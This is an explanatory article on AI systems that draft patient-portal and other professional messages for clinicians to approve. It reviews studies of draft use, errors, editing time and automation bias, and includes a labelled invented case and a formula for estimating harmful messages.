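# AI systems that draft messages professionals send under their own names

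## Drafting assistants and how they produce a message

A drafting assistant is an AI system that writes a message for a person to approve, edit or discard before anything is sent in that person's name. Doctors and nurses use such systems to answer patients, and customer service agents use them to answer complaints. Some therapists and coaches use them to write to clients between sessions. The patient portal, the secure website or app where patients read their test results and write to their clinic, is by far the best documented setting. Hospital software logs portal messages and what clinicians do with each draft, so researchers can count both.

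A drafting assistant differs from a chatbot in that a person sends what it writes. Epic, an American company whose software holds the patient records of more than 3,700 hospitals by its own count, sells both. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) describes Art as Epic's assistant for clinicians and Emmie as a chatbot that talks with patients directly inside MyChart, the company's portal. Since March 2026, a version called Ask Emmie has answered patients' health questions using their own records as context. A reply that begins as one of Art's drafts reaches the patient as a message from the doctor.

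Fixed templates are an older way to save typing, and some teams still prefer them. *Real-world deployment and longitudinal evaluation of a human-in-the-loop telemedicine communication support system* describes a system that sends reminders about missing measurements and appointments, and notices about abnormal readings. Rules trigger each message, based for example on a change in weight over one, three or eight days. A language model helped to write the templates, but clinicians and telemedicine staff reviewed and refined them before any patient saw the wording. Templates cannot answer questions that nobody foresaw, whereas a drafting assistant will produce an answer to nearly any question. However, the professional about to send that answer is the first person to read it.

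The closest human equivalent to a drafting assistant is a ghostwriter, such as a nurse who prepares replies for a physician to sign. But a nurse can phone the patient, ask the physician what she meant, or refuse to write the reply, and can lose their licence. Drafting software also produces replies that no clinic would pay a person to write. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York health system and found that the software drafted a reply to every incoming message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

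### The four parties

The *sender* is the professional whose name is on the message. Senders see the incoming message and the draft, and can open the full record if they take the time. They generally do not see the instructions that shaped the draft. They mostly want to give a decent answer and get through their inbox.

The *recipient* is the patient, client or customer who reads the message. Recipients see the text and the sender's name, but usually have no contact with the AI system. Unless someone tells them, which is usually called *disclosure*, they cannot know whether the sender wrote the whole message or only approved a draft. They want an answer to their question and, presumably, some sign that a person who knows their case has thought about it.

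The *deployer* is the hospital, practice or company that installs the assistant and sets its instructions. Its managers tend to look at overall figures, such as hours spent in the inbox or the *use rate*, the share of available drafts that senders choose to start from. They want faster replies, less exhausted staff and no lawsuits.

The *developer* builds the model or the product around it, and is often several companies. In the Dutch hospital described in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, OpenAI's GPT-4 ran on Microsoft's cloud service inside Epic's record software. Developers want deployers to keep paying. Tangri, Cheungpasitporn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care* that hospital contracts often forbid developers to train on patient data. This protects privacy, but it also means that developers may learn very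 little about individual messages, and the company best placed to fix a recurring fault may never hear of it.

### Models, prompts and training

A *language model* is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing which word or fragment is likely to come next and adding one. It learned those likelihoods from a very large body of writing, so it easily produces polite, well-formed sentences. Whether a sentence is right for a particular patient depends heavily on the other text the model receives with the question.

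The text given to the model is the *prompt*. It contains the message being answered, along with instructions the recipient never sees about who the reply is from, how long it should be, and what to avoid. It can also include worked examples. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI in Patient Portal*, a tutorial from July 2026, covers prompts with no example, one, or several, where the examples help the model generalise the intended pattern.

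*Retrieval* is the step in which ordinary software looks up facts and copies them into the prompt. At UW Health in Wisconsin, according to *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers in responding*, short commands in the prompt template each pulled a given type of data (medicines, laboratory results, age) from the record. The commands fetched the fields that somebody had listed in advance, whatever the patient asked about.

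*Fine-tuning* changes the model itself by training it further on examples of the task. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* reports one such attempt. The training data included 499,286 portal messages paired with clinicians' real replies, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Four primary care physicians then rated replies to ten messages and preferred those from GPT-4, which had no such extra training. *Preference optimisation* also changes the model, but it uses pairs of outputs in which someone, seldom the recipient, has marked one as better. This training makes the model more likely to produce text like the outputs marked as better.

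Most hospitals probably never modify the model, but they can control the prompt and the data that go into it, and there is some evidence that these matter a good deal. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. On a five-point scale, Epic's drafts averaged 2.95, while drafts from systems that the institution managed itself averaged 4.27 with GPT-4.1 and 4.39 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The choice between those two models made little difference, but both of the institution's systems scored more than a point above Epic's. The test was small and used selected messages, and Epic's drafts may have come from a weaker model, so the prompt and data may not explain the whole gap. Cao and colleagues did not measure editing time or patient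 outcomes.

### From the patient's message to the reply

The patient sends a message through the portal to the clinician's inbox, which Epic calls the In Basket. Before anyone opens it, the system sorts it into one of four categories that Epic chose: general questions, test results, medications, and paperwork. In the Dutch hospital, a smaller and cheaper model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did the sorting. According to the same description, the patient also picks a category before sending, but the description doesn't include a rule for when the two categories differ.

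Each message category has its own prompt. The Dutch prompts combined specific instructions and the patient's message with items such as name, age, allergies, medication list and future appointments. UW Health added the most recent clinical note. In the version that a New York team tested for *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages*, the prompt included recent results for messages about laboratory results and the list of current medicines for refill requests. If the system misclassifies a message, the model may get the wrong part of the record, and the finished draft will not show the error.

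The model then writes the draft. All three of these hospitals used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and published studies lag well behind what hospitals run today. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, from the University of California San Diego, reproduces one draft. The patient had evidently written about a knee, an elbow and some tests. The draft expressed pleasure that the knee was better and raised the possibility of an x-ray or physical therapy for the elbow. It left that decision to an appointment, whose date it gave, and said that no test results were available yet. Many of these details appear to come directly from the retrieved fields. Before any employee had reviewed the draft, it already ended with an automatic line stating that software had generated part of the message and that a named employee had reviewed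 and edited it.

In the last step, the clinician sees the patient's message with the draft beside or beneath it, and either starts from the draft or opens a blank reply. In San Diego, the physician answered the knee-and-elbow message in 59 words, compared with 103 in the draft. In another San Diego example, the physician kept the draft's first paragraph and added more details about the patient to the second. The system relies on this kind of editing, which two psychological tendencies could weaken. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes and to discount evidence against it. *Anchoring* is the influence of a first version on the final text, even when the writer is free to change everything. Some of the findings on how often clinicians use drafts and how many errors they catch are worrying.

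Much of the information about a patient never reaches the model. The prompt usually leaves out older notes, scanned letters from other hospitals, anything the patient bought at a pharmacy without a prescription, and what the physician remembers from the last visit, such as that the patient plays down symptoms or that his wife writes his messages for him. The model also gets only one turn, while clinicians often need to ask something before they can advise. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* found this pattern in its training data, and models trained on those replies sometimes produced a list of questions instead of an answer. A general-purpose model instructed to draft a reply is more likely to answer without asking questions first.

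Drafting a reply does not include checking whether the incoming message is urgent. The July 2026 tutorial treats flagging urgent messages as a separate task with its own prompt, so a deployer can install either one without the other. Without flagging, an emergency is handled the same way as a request for a school form, and the two drafted replies may have the same pleasant tone.

### Therapy, coaching and customer service

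Drafting assistants in other fields, such as customer service, follow the same basic process as those in medicine. Customer service conversations are often live, and the agent may have several chats open. A suggested reply appears within seconds, sometimes as a button that sends it unchanged. The assistant retrieves information from help pages, order histories and earlier answers to similar complaints rather than from a medical record. The deployer has usually decided the company's position, so the agent has less to add than a physician does, and a customer who gets a poor answer can object immediately.

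In text-based therapy and peer support, the message is itself part of the help. There may be little structured data to retrieve, since the important information is in the thread and in the therapist's memory of what the client said, or avoided saying, last month. Some assistants in this field therefore start from the sender's own draft and suggest a warmer or clearer version, which leaves more of the thinking to the sender.

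Coaching has the fewest formal controls. Many coaches hold no licence and share no record system with anyone. A coach who works alone may paste a client's message into a general chatbot and copy the answer back. This coach is both sender and deployer, so nobody else wrote the instructions or can review the drafts afterwards.

### Why hospitals adopted them

Patients were messaging their doctors online before software could draft the replies. The US HITECH Act of 2009 paid hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic records and asked them to offer secure messaging, among other things, in return. Hu and colleagues report that nearly 90% of US health systems now have a patient portal. The pandemic led more patients to contact their doctors online, and they have continued to do so.

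A study led by researchers at NYU Langone Health, published in JAMA in June 2026, used Epic records for more than 140 million patients to measure growth in portal messages. The number of messages rose by 153% between 2020 and 2025, and patients sent 1.34 billion over the whole period. Phone calls fell by only 6% and office visits rose by 17%, according to AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026), so clinicians got the messages on top of the work they already had. One organisation, the hospitals and clinics of BJC and Washington University in St. Louis, handles more than 5 million messages a year, according to WashU.

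Much of that work was, and probably still is, unpaid. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, note that Medicare's billing codes cover a message only if it calls for a medical decision and takes more than five minutes of a clinician's time within seven days. They also cite a study of over 1,700 physicians in which requests for medical advice were associated with more after-hours work. A tool that drafts every reply is therefore an obvious thing for a hospital manager to try, particularly when the company that runs the hospital's records offers it.

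Epic announced its pilot of AI-drafted replies in April 2023. By its users' meeting in August 2024, the company counted 150 health systems and medical groups as users and 1 million drafts a month, as Fierce Healthcare's *Epic touts new AI applications to streamline charting and bring research insights* reported. Patients in the JAMA study sent about 19 million messages a month on average, so Epic was drafting replies to perhaps one message in twenty, and the people replying discarded most of those drafts.

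Use has grown since. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 19% of physicians reported using AI to draft portal replies, up from 9% in 2024. The survey ran in January and February 2026, and 1,342 physicians answered that question. *Where AI Adoption Is Growing for Health Systems* (Asser, 2026) reports that 36% of 120 health systems surveyed had adopted draft replies, after growth of 80% in a year, which implies about 20% the year before. The two results are compatible because a health system counts as an adopter once it turns the tool on for anyone, and physicians who have the tool may not use it.

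Broader figures on AI use are an imprecise measure of drafting because they also include note-taking, chart summaries and much else. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI in their record system in 2024, and Epic said in March 2026 that more than 85% of its customers used its AI.

The tools now also draft messages that no patient asked for. At Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, Art drafts an explanation when a clinician reviews a laboratory or imaging result. The organisation reports 32% fewer follow-up messages about results when clinicians started from Art's draft. If that holds up, it is a real benefit, since patients who understand their results have less reason to write back worried. But clinicians choose when to use the draft, and they may well use it for simpler results,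 which would have prompted fewer questions anyway.

By late 2025, there was no clear evidence that the drafts saved time. Tangri and colleagues summarize the evidence from the rollouts as suggesting that drafts may reduce mental effort but don't save much time. Hospitals went ahead anyway, and less effort may be reason enough for a clinician with forty messages left at the end of the day.

### An invented example: ibuprofen and dark stools

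The following case is invented but ordinary. A 71-year-old man takes apixaban, a blood thinner, because an irregular heartbeat puts him at risk of a stroke. On a Tuesday evening he messages his family doctor through the patient portal to ask if he can take ibuprofen for his back, which has hurt since he moved some furniture at the weekend. He adds that his stomach has been a little off and that his stools have been very dark, which he blames on something he ate.

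The system sorts this as a general question. In this clinic the prompt for general questions carries the patient's age, allergies and next appointment. It does not carry his medication list, which goes only into refill requests. The model produces this draft:

"I'm sorry to hear your back has been hurting from moving furniture. Ibuprofen can help, though it's best to take it with food because it can be hard on the stomach. Gentle stretching and a heating pad can help too. If your back hasn't improved in two weeks, we can check it at your appointment on the 14th."

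This reply is dangerous for this patient, though it would be fine for many others with a sore back. Taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner raises the risk of serious bleeding, and dark stools can mean that bleeding in the stomach or upper gut has already started. He should not take the ibuprofen, and he needs urgent care that same evening, which probably calls for a phone call rather than a portal message.

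The draft's fault is an *error of omission*. It lacks a warning about the drug and an instruction to get help, though nothing it does say looks wrong. The missing medication list partly explains the lack of a warning. It does not explain the lack of an instruction to get help, because the patient's message mentioned the dark stools and the model had the full message.

The doctor can see the message and the draft on one screen, but she has to click into the chart to see that the patient takes apixaban, a blood thinner. It is 6:40 and she has thirty more messages to get through. If she sends the draft unchanged, the patient will read a kind note from a doctor he has known for years and take ibuprofen with his dinner, which raises his risk of bleeding while he is on apixaban.

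## Medical drafts: their errors and what review catches

### What drafts get wrong

One of the earliest tests of medical drafts turned up a reply that missed an emergency, like the invented one about ibuprofen. In 2024 Chen and colleagues put together 100 hypothetical messages from cancer patients, each with a simulated medical record, and had GPT-4 draft the replies. Six radiation oncologists assessed them. Hu and colleagues' review reports that about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death if a doctor sent them unedited. The drafts also contained more patient education and fewer direct instructions than the doctors' own replies.

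In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025) say such replies were dangerous because they misjudged how urgent the situation was or did not make the urgency clear. A reply can accurately describe the possible causes of a symptom and still leave someone at home who should be in an ambulance. The 7% figure is a poor guide to the average draft today because GPT-4 dates from 2023, the messages were hypothetical, and people in cancer treatment are sicker than most people who write to a clinic.

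Lee and colleagues examined drafts for real primary care messages at Ohio State University, where six clinicians began trying Epic's tool in September 2023. The tool then ran on the weaker GPT-3.5. Staff picked 200 messages for variety and rewrote the prompts over several rounds. Two physicians then judged 201 drafts from the last rounds against a standard framework for medical communication. They found only strengths in 53 drafts, only faults in 55 and both in 93, so nearly three in four had at least one fault.

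Some of these faults were mild, such as a stock phrase that did not suit the occasion. The physicians most often faulted the information itself, which they did in 89 drafts. In 58 of those, at least one of them thought the draft failed to address what the patient wanted to know. They marked 32 for wrong assumptions about how the clinic works and 21 for false information, and a draft could have more than one of these problems. One draft, for example, would have given information about donating blood to a patient who asked about donating a kidney.

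The two physicians saw only the message and the draft, not the chart. In the ibuprofen case, they could have noticed the dark stools but not the apixaban, so this kind of count probably misses some of the most dangerous omissions.

Cao and colleagues compared Epic's drafts with those of two in-house systems in radiation oncology and gave their six reviewers access to the patients' records. The reviewers found errors that only someone with the chart could find. For one man with prostate cancer, all three systems drafted a recommendation to repeat a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) every six months, an interval that is reasonable for many patients but was wrong for him. One draft from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the highest average rating, mentioned a medicine that was not in the patient's chart. Another included an incorrect instruction to fast before a PSA test.

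Epic's drafts had a different weakness. Some reviewers complained that the drafts offered acknowledgement and reassurance without directly answering the question. Their completeness scores also fell by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale for each extra point of message difficulty, while those of the in-house drafts barely declined. Cao and colleagues suggest that the in-house systems may have done better because they retrieved more of the record and had looser instructions.

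These reviews don't provide an error rate, because the reviewers mentioned errors only in passing, in free-text comments. A rate might not have been very stable anyway, because the reviewers agreed much less about correctness than about empathy. Their agreement was 0.25 for correctness and 0.61 for empathy, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

### Use, editing and time

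Clinicians discard most drafts, and the drafts they keep save them less time than one might expect. The three studies behind these findings measured different things. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) counted used drafts in nine Colorado clinics and surveyed the staff. *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a 2026 study of turnaround for nearly a million replies at Columbia University's medical center. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises another 2026 study, in which Poursoltan and colleagues sorted physicians' edits by type.

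| Setting | Drafts used | Editing | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 162 clinicians | 20% | – | No change in reading, writing or total time | Hu and colleagues |
| Colorado, 166 users | 12% | 12% of surveyed physicians and advanced practice clinicians said significant edits were rarely needed | 46% of the same group said they replied faster | English and colleagues |
| UC San Diego, 10,679 replies | – | Replies got longer; examples show kept pleasantries and changed substance | Longer reading, no change in replying | Hu and colleagues |
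| NYU, 75 health professionals | 19% | – | Turnaround 7% shorter | *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses* |
| Dutch hospital, 919 replies | 58% | 43% of used drafts kept at least a tenth of their wording | 153 seconds with such a draft, 157 without | *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* |
| Poursoltan and colleagues, 2026 | – | Scheduling edits took the most time in total, clinical interpretation the most per message | – | Xi |
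| Columbia, 983,154 first responses | – | – | Turnaround 30% shorter with a draft, 9% longer overall after the rollout | Yesil |

Editing accounts for much of the gap between the Dutch use rate and the others. Clinicians there started from the draft in 529 of 919 replies but replaced nearly all of it in 302 of those. The other 227, a quarter of all replies, kept a substantial part of the draft's wording. The researchers suspect that some clinicians clicked on the draft by accident. Among departments that shared the same prompts, use ranged from 21% in oncology to 100% in orthopaedics.

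Views of the tool also differed by staff role. In Colorado, 11 of the 12 nurses said that it let them reply more quickly, compared with 20 of 43 physicians and advanced practice clinicians. Eight nurses, or two-thirds, saw minimal risk of giving incorrect information, compared with 28% of the other group. English and colleagues think that physicians may get harder messages, which are also harder for the model. Another possible explanation is that nurses were less likely to recognise some of the errors, but the survey cannot distinguish between the two.

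The main reason for the small savings is that a draft adds reading. Without one, a doctor reads the patient's message, decides what to say and types it. With one, she reads the message, reads the draft, compares it with what she knows, and then decides what to keep before she changes anything. In the Dutch hospital, clinicians who kept a good part of the draft took a median of 53 seconds between opening the message and starting the reply, compared with 34 seconds for those who started blank. They then spent 74 seconds writing instead of 88. So they lost 19 seconds and gained 14, and the small difference in median total time was well within chance. (The medians for the two stages don't add up to the median for the whole.)

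Those clinicians did send longer messages, 54 words compared with 34, which is a benefit that timing doesn't measure if patients want fuller answers. But clinicians who started from a bad draft and replaced nearly all of it took 171 seconds, longer than when they started from a blank page. At Ohio State, two of the six clinicians left the pilot early and the other four all voted against adopting the tool, partly because reviewing and editing drafts added to their mental load.

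The time clinicians spend dismissing unused drafts can also cancel the time they save on the drafts they use. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts the saving at about 20 seconds per message. If a clinician saves 20 seconds on each draft she uses, but uses only one in five and glances at each of the other four for five seconds, she saves no time overall. The five seconds is an assumption.

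Something similar may have happened at Columbia, where the tool went live in December 2024. Clinicians who used a draft answered 29.5% faster, yet overall turnaround rose by 8.6% after the rollout. Yesil blames the extra steps the software adds to existing habits. Clinicians may also choose drafts mainly for easy messages they would have answered quickly anyway, which could explain part of the pattern. The study was observational and covered only one site, so other changes at the hospital may have lengthened the wait.

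In the Columbia data, using drafts also changed when doctors replied. For questions about test results that arrived in the daytime, using a draft lowered the share of after-hours replies by 3.67 percentage points. For messages that arrived outside working hours, it raised that share by 4.52 points. Overall, after-hours work did not change significantly. Patients who write at night may get a quicker answer, while doctors who would have waited until morning reply from home.

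The case for the drafts therefore rests more on reduced effort than on time saved. At Stanford, clinicians reported a lower task load and less work exhaustion after the pilot, but only 73 of the 162 completed both surveys, and there was no comparison group. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a 2026 study of health professionals who use generative AI for documentation, users estimated that they saved about 26 minutes a day, but their documentation burden did not differ significantly from that of comparable non-users. Checking and editing probably took up some of the time saved.

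### The ophthalmology experiment

Use rates are little help in understanding what happens between opening a draft and sending it. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) studied that step directly with nine ophthalmologists at Sankara Eye Hospital in India, each of whom performed at least ten cataract operations a week. The study used 144 common questions about cataract surgery, taken from a chatbot that Indian patients had used.

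The doctors answered questions in three ways. In the first, they wrote from scratch. In the second, they got a draft from GPT-4o and could edit it directly. In the third, they could change the draft only by giving the model written instructions, and the changes appeared with additions in green and deletions in red. Each doctor wrote 48 answers, 16 in each way, and every question got one answer of each kind, for a total of 432 answers. Doctors from another group then rated the answers for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of harm, without knowing which method the writer had used. Each answer got two ratings.

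| | Written from scratch | Draft edited directly | Draft changed by instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a harmful rating, of 144 | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| Drafts that the doctor changed, of 144 | – | 34 | 51 |
| Mean length in characters | 90 | 335 | 352 |
| Mean seconds per answer | 52 | 28 | 46 |
| Mean seconds when the doctor changed the draft | – | 50 | 85 |

In direct editing, the doctors changed only 34 of 144 drafts and accepted the other 110 unchanged. The averages imply that they spent about 21 seconds on each unchanged draft, enough time to read a question and a short paragraph but not much more. Editing a draft saved almost no time, since it took 50 seconds and writing a fresh answer took 52.

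Some of the doctors' corrections were important. One draft said that surgeons do not put a needle in the eye during cataract surgery, and a doctor corrected it to say that they do. Another advised six hours without food beforehand, which suits a general anaesthetic, but cataract surgery usually needs only a local one, for which two hours is enough. Most edits were less important. Across both ways of editing, the doctors made 63 deletions, 43 additions and 27 corrections, and they almost always cut the closing advice to consult a doctor.

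Doctors also approved statements they would not have written themselves. One draft said that the patient could take a head bath, which wets the hair and face, one week after surgery. The doctor would have said two weeks, but left the draft unchanged because it was "not completely wrong". Other doctors described the same habit, and a few admitted to skipping small changes that would have adapted the answer to Indian practice.

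Yet the answers that began as drafts were rated better on accuracy, completeness and harm than the ones the doctors wrote themselves. This is probably the best evidence in favour of drafting assistants in medicine, and it comes from the same experiment that shows doctors approving text with little checking. Hu and colleagues describe a smaller study of retina questions with a similar result. Answers by a specialist working with GPT-4 scored best for quality and took less time than answers by a specialist alone.

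The result may not generalize, for several reasons. The doctors' own answers averaged only 90 characters. Longer answers would have taken more typing, and the hospital did not pay the doctors for taking part. The raters were not told which answers came from drafts, but they could probably guess, because the drafted answers were longer and better punctuated. More importantly, the questions were general and not about particular patients. A model trained on a lot of text about cataract surgery is well suited to answering "Can I swim?", but the experiment did not test whether drafts would overlook details of a patient's case, such as an unusual list of medicines.

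Clinicians seem to edit drafts much more when replying to real portal messages. Guo and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and found that clinicians in live pilots nearly always needed to edit before sending. Hu and colleagues report that only 2.6% of drafts at UW Health went out with little or no change. The ophthalmologists' 110 untouched drafts probably reflect both how well the model handled standard questions and how lightly the doctors checked its answers.

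### Automation bias, anchoring and missing information

Because of automation bias, a doctor who has a draft can get by with checking whether anything in it is bad enough to fix, rather than working out what the patient should do, as she would with a blank page. The head-bath answer passed that check even though the doctor's own advice differed from it by a week. Lee and colleagues found something related at Ohio State. After looking through the drafts for faults, their two reviewers would still have started from about 57% of the general ones and 45% of the clerical ones, though many of those would have needed major edits.

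The patient with the head bath may not have lost anything. Surgeons differ on such intervals, and one of the ophthalmologists pointed out that a hospital would want all of them to give the same one. A doctor who defers to the draft gives up a personal habit if the draft reflects good guidance, but if it reflects an average of advice from elsewhere, she sets aside what she knows about her own patients. One doctor in the experiment gave the example of swimming, which may mean a well for a rural patient and a pool for a city patient.

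Anchoring appears even in the drafts that doctors edited. Their edits cut those drafts from an average of 356 characters to 264, still almost three times the length of what they wrote unaided. Yet the same doctors said that they preferred short answers and would simply say "no" to a patient who asked about swimming. In Chen's oncology simulation, too, the replies that doctors wrote with the model's help were longer than their own and more alike. At least one ophthalmologist believed that the drafts affected doctors' judgment, saying "It changes our mindset." But neither experiment isolates such a shift, since doctors may have kept some of the text because typing is tiring and deleting takes thought.

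Missing warnings are harder for doctors to notice than wrong sentences, which they can also easily miss but can at least check against what they know. To notice a missing warning, a doctor has to work out independently what a good reply would contain and compare the draft with that, which is most of the work the draft was supposed to save. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations, gives the same reason why omissions are so hard to find. The simulation studies it covers also found that consequential errors persist under controlled conditions.

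Writing from scratch seems to prompt a useful worry about leaving something out. One ophthalmologist said that without a draft she always wondered, "Am I forgetting something?" A draft that looks complete may reduce that worry. Even so, raters scored the unaided answers well below the drafted ones for completeness. A long list of precautions after an operation is hard for a person to recall in full, but a language model does it easily.

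So a draft can reduce omissions that come from forgetting general medical knowledge, but it does little for those that depend on facts about the patient that nobody put in the prompt. In the ibuprofen case, the only safeguard is for the doctor to open the chart, and she has no particular reason to do that when the draft is fluent and looks sensible.

How much review catches in practice remains uncertain. *For the record* cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition, so review can work very well. However, a doctor who checks a dictated note remembers what she said, and a misheard word often looks odd on the page. When she checks a portal draft, she has usually not formed an answer yet, so she has no memory of the right text to compare it with. The ophthalmology experiment does not show how much review catches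 either, because the researchers did not plant known errors and count how many reviewers missed.

### What might help

The most direct way to counter both biases is for the doctor to read the patient's message and decide on the advice before opening the draft. Lee and colleagues suggest a stricter version, in which the clinician writes the reply and the AI system only proofreads it. This protects the doctor's judgment, but the doctor has to type the whole reply, and in the ophthalmology experiment writing from scratch took nearly twice as long as reviewing a draft. A lighter version might ask for a single click on "routine", "needs the chart" or "call today" before the draft appears. For the man with dark stools, that click could be enough. On a list of forty messages, though, some doctors will surely click "routine" by reflex, and none of the studies above tested how many.

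There is more evidence for shorter drafts, at least for saving time. In the Dutch hospital, replies that kept a good part of a short draft (up to 42 words) took a median of 117 seconds in total, compared with 198 seconds for drafts of more than 78 words. Nearly all of the difference came from time spent writing. Staff spent about 55 seconds before starting the reply whatever the draft's length, which suggests that they spent much of that time reading the patient's message and deciding what to do. Short drafts also tend to answer simple questions, so shortening every draft would not bring every reply down to 117 seconds.

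Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports physicians' impression that drafts save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages, but that a draft needing heavy rewriting may take longer than writing from scratch. Sharma and colleagues propose drafts of two sentences by default, with the option to expand. At NYU, physicians preferred shorter drafts, but support staff preferred more empathetic ones, so one length may not suit everyone.

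The effect of short drafts on safety is harder to predict. They have less room for false statements and give the doctor less text to check, but they also omit more. A two-line draft may look unfinished, which could prompt the doctor to add what she knows, whereas a long draft that omits the one important warning looks thorough.

Highlighting doubtful passages would direct the doctor's attention to the sentences most likely to be wrong. The ophthalmologists had a similar aid in coloured markings that showed each change the model made. In five cases the model carried out an instruction wrongly, for example by deleting the second sentence when the doctor had asked it to remove the third, and the markings helped the doctors notice and fix such errors. Software can identify changes with certainty, but judging whether a medical statement is doubtful is much harder, and a doctor may check unmarked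 sentences less carefully.

Highlighting also can't mark omissions. The software can reliably list what information the prompt included and what it left out. A line above the draft reading "medication list not included" would need no medical judgment from the model, and in the ibuprofen case it would have shown what was missing. But if the line appears above every draft, doctors will soon stop reading it. An automatic error checker, such as the one Stanford has developed, can also review the draft before or after the doctor does.

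The simplest remedy for missing patient facts is to supply them. In Colorado, including the assessment and plan from the clinician's last note made some drafts useful. One draft about swollen knuckles correctly drew on a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis, even though the patient had written "swallow" for "swollen". Drafts with more context can still contain errors, such as the wrong PSA interval in Cao and colleagues' comparison. The added context may even make errors harder to spot, because a draft that mentions the patient's diagnosis reads as if someone had studied the case. Clinicians thought about 70% of the in-house drafts in that comparison needed no editing, against 28% of Epic's, and doctors who see mostly clean drafts will probably check each one less carefully.

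### Estimating how many harmful messages go out

A hospital can organise these figures with a short formula. The expected number of harmful messages sent is

**N × u × e × (1 − c)**

where N is the number of messages for which a draft is available, u is the use rate, e is the share of used drafts with a serious error, and c is the share of those errors that the sender catches and corrects before sending. The last factor is 1 − c because only the uncaught errors reach a patient.

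UC San Diego's *Study reveals AI enhances physician patient communication* gives about 200 messages per physician per week, or about 100,000 a year for a group of ten physicians working 50 weeks. If every message came with a draft and the physicians used 20% of the drafts, close to the rates at Stanford and NYU, they would use 20,000 a year. If 1% of those contained a serious error and the physicians caught 90% of the errors, they would miss 20 out of 200 and send one harmful message every two and a half weeks.

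The 1% and the 90% catch rate are assumptions for illustration, and the result is very sensitive to them. Using the 7% from the oncology simulation instead of 1% gives 140. Keeping the 1% but lowering the catch rate to 50% gives 100.

The formula also shows how better drafts could lead to more harm. Suppose a new model halves the error rate to 0.5%. The physicians like it, so they use 40% of drafts instead of 20%, and because errors are now rare, they check less carefully and catch 80% instead of 90%. The number of harmful messages doubles, from 20 to 40. The risk per drafted reply stays the same, because the less careful checking cancels out the lower error rate, but physicians now send twice as many drafted replies.

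The formula would give a nearly meaningless result if filled in with published numbers, such as Colorado's use rate, Chen's error rate and the catch rate for dictated notes. The studies count different things. Colorado's 12% is a share of all drafts generated, while the Dutch 58% is a share of the replies clinicians sent. Chen's oncologists estimated what an unedited draft could do to a patient, while Lee's reviewers recorded any communication failure, even a clumsy phrase. The models also differ, ranging from GPT-3.5 to systems of 2026.

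The error rate in the formula is for used drafts, but most studies of draft quality rate all drafts. Clinicians discard many of the bad ones, so the used drafts should be better on average. The Stanford comparison of used and discarded drafts provides evidence on this. However, clinicians can only discard a draft for a fault they notice, so drafts with omissions that are easy to miss will tend to be used.

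For the same reason, a single catch rate hides differences between types of error. Suppose that half of the 200 serious errors in the example are false statements, of which the physicians catch 95%, and half are omissions, of which they catch 50%. Then 5 false statements and 50 omissions get through. A hospital that tested its physicians only on planted false statements would measure a catch rate of 95% and expect 10 harmful messages a year instead of 55.

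The factors also vary together, so multiplying their averages gives the wrong answer. For example, physicians might answer half the messages in the daytime, when they use 10% of drafts and catch 95% of serious errors, and half in the evening, when they are tired, use 30% and catch 60%. With the error rate still at 1%, the daytime would yield 2.5 harmful messages a year and the evening 60, for a total of 62.5. Calculating from the average use rate of 20% and catch rate of 77.5% would give only 45. The Columbia finding that drafts shift some replies into the evening suggests this could happen in practice, but nobody there measured how carefully clinicians read at night.

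A hospital that wants a usable estimate has to measure all the factors on its own messages, using one definition of serious error. It could also measure e × (1 − c) directly by having clinicians with chart access rate the replies it sent. The ophthalmology experiment did roughly this, but without charts. Raters judged 7 of 144 directly edited answers harmful, about 5%. That figure describes short answers to standard questions, judged by one hospital's idea of harm, so it would be a mistake to apply it to family doctors' inboxes.

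The formula counts only the harm that passes through drafts, but doctors who write unaided also make serious mistakes. If h is the share of unaided replies that are harmful, drafts reduce harm whenever e × (1 − c) is smaller than h. In the worked example, e × (1 − c) is 0.1%, or 20 harmful messages in 20,000. That would be an improvement if the same physicians, writing the same replies themselves, sent more than 20 harmful ones. In the ophthalmology experiment, the unaided rate was 14 in 144, about 10%, and the drafts halved it. The studies so far provide no comparable figure for ordinary portal messages, which physicians answer with easy access to the patient's chart and other messages waiting.

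## Therapy, peer support and coaching

Someone who writes to a therapist about a death in the family relies on the therapist to read the message, think about it and respond as a person who knows them. Many clients pay for that attention by the hour. They may not be asking a question, whereas a patient who asks whether he can swim after a cataract operation mainly needs the right answer. People who use peer support or coaching rely on much the same attention. In peer support, volunteers with little or no training answer strangers who are having a hard time. In coaching, a client works with someone towards a goal such as losing weight or changing careers.

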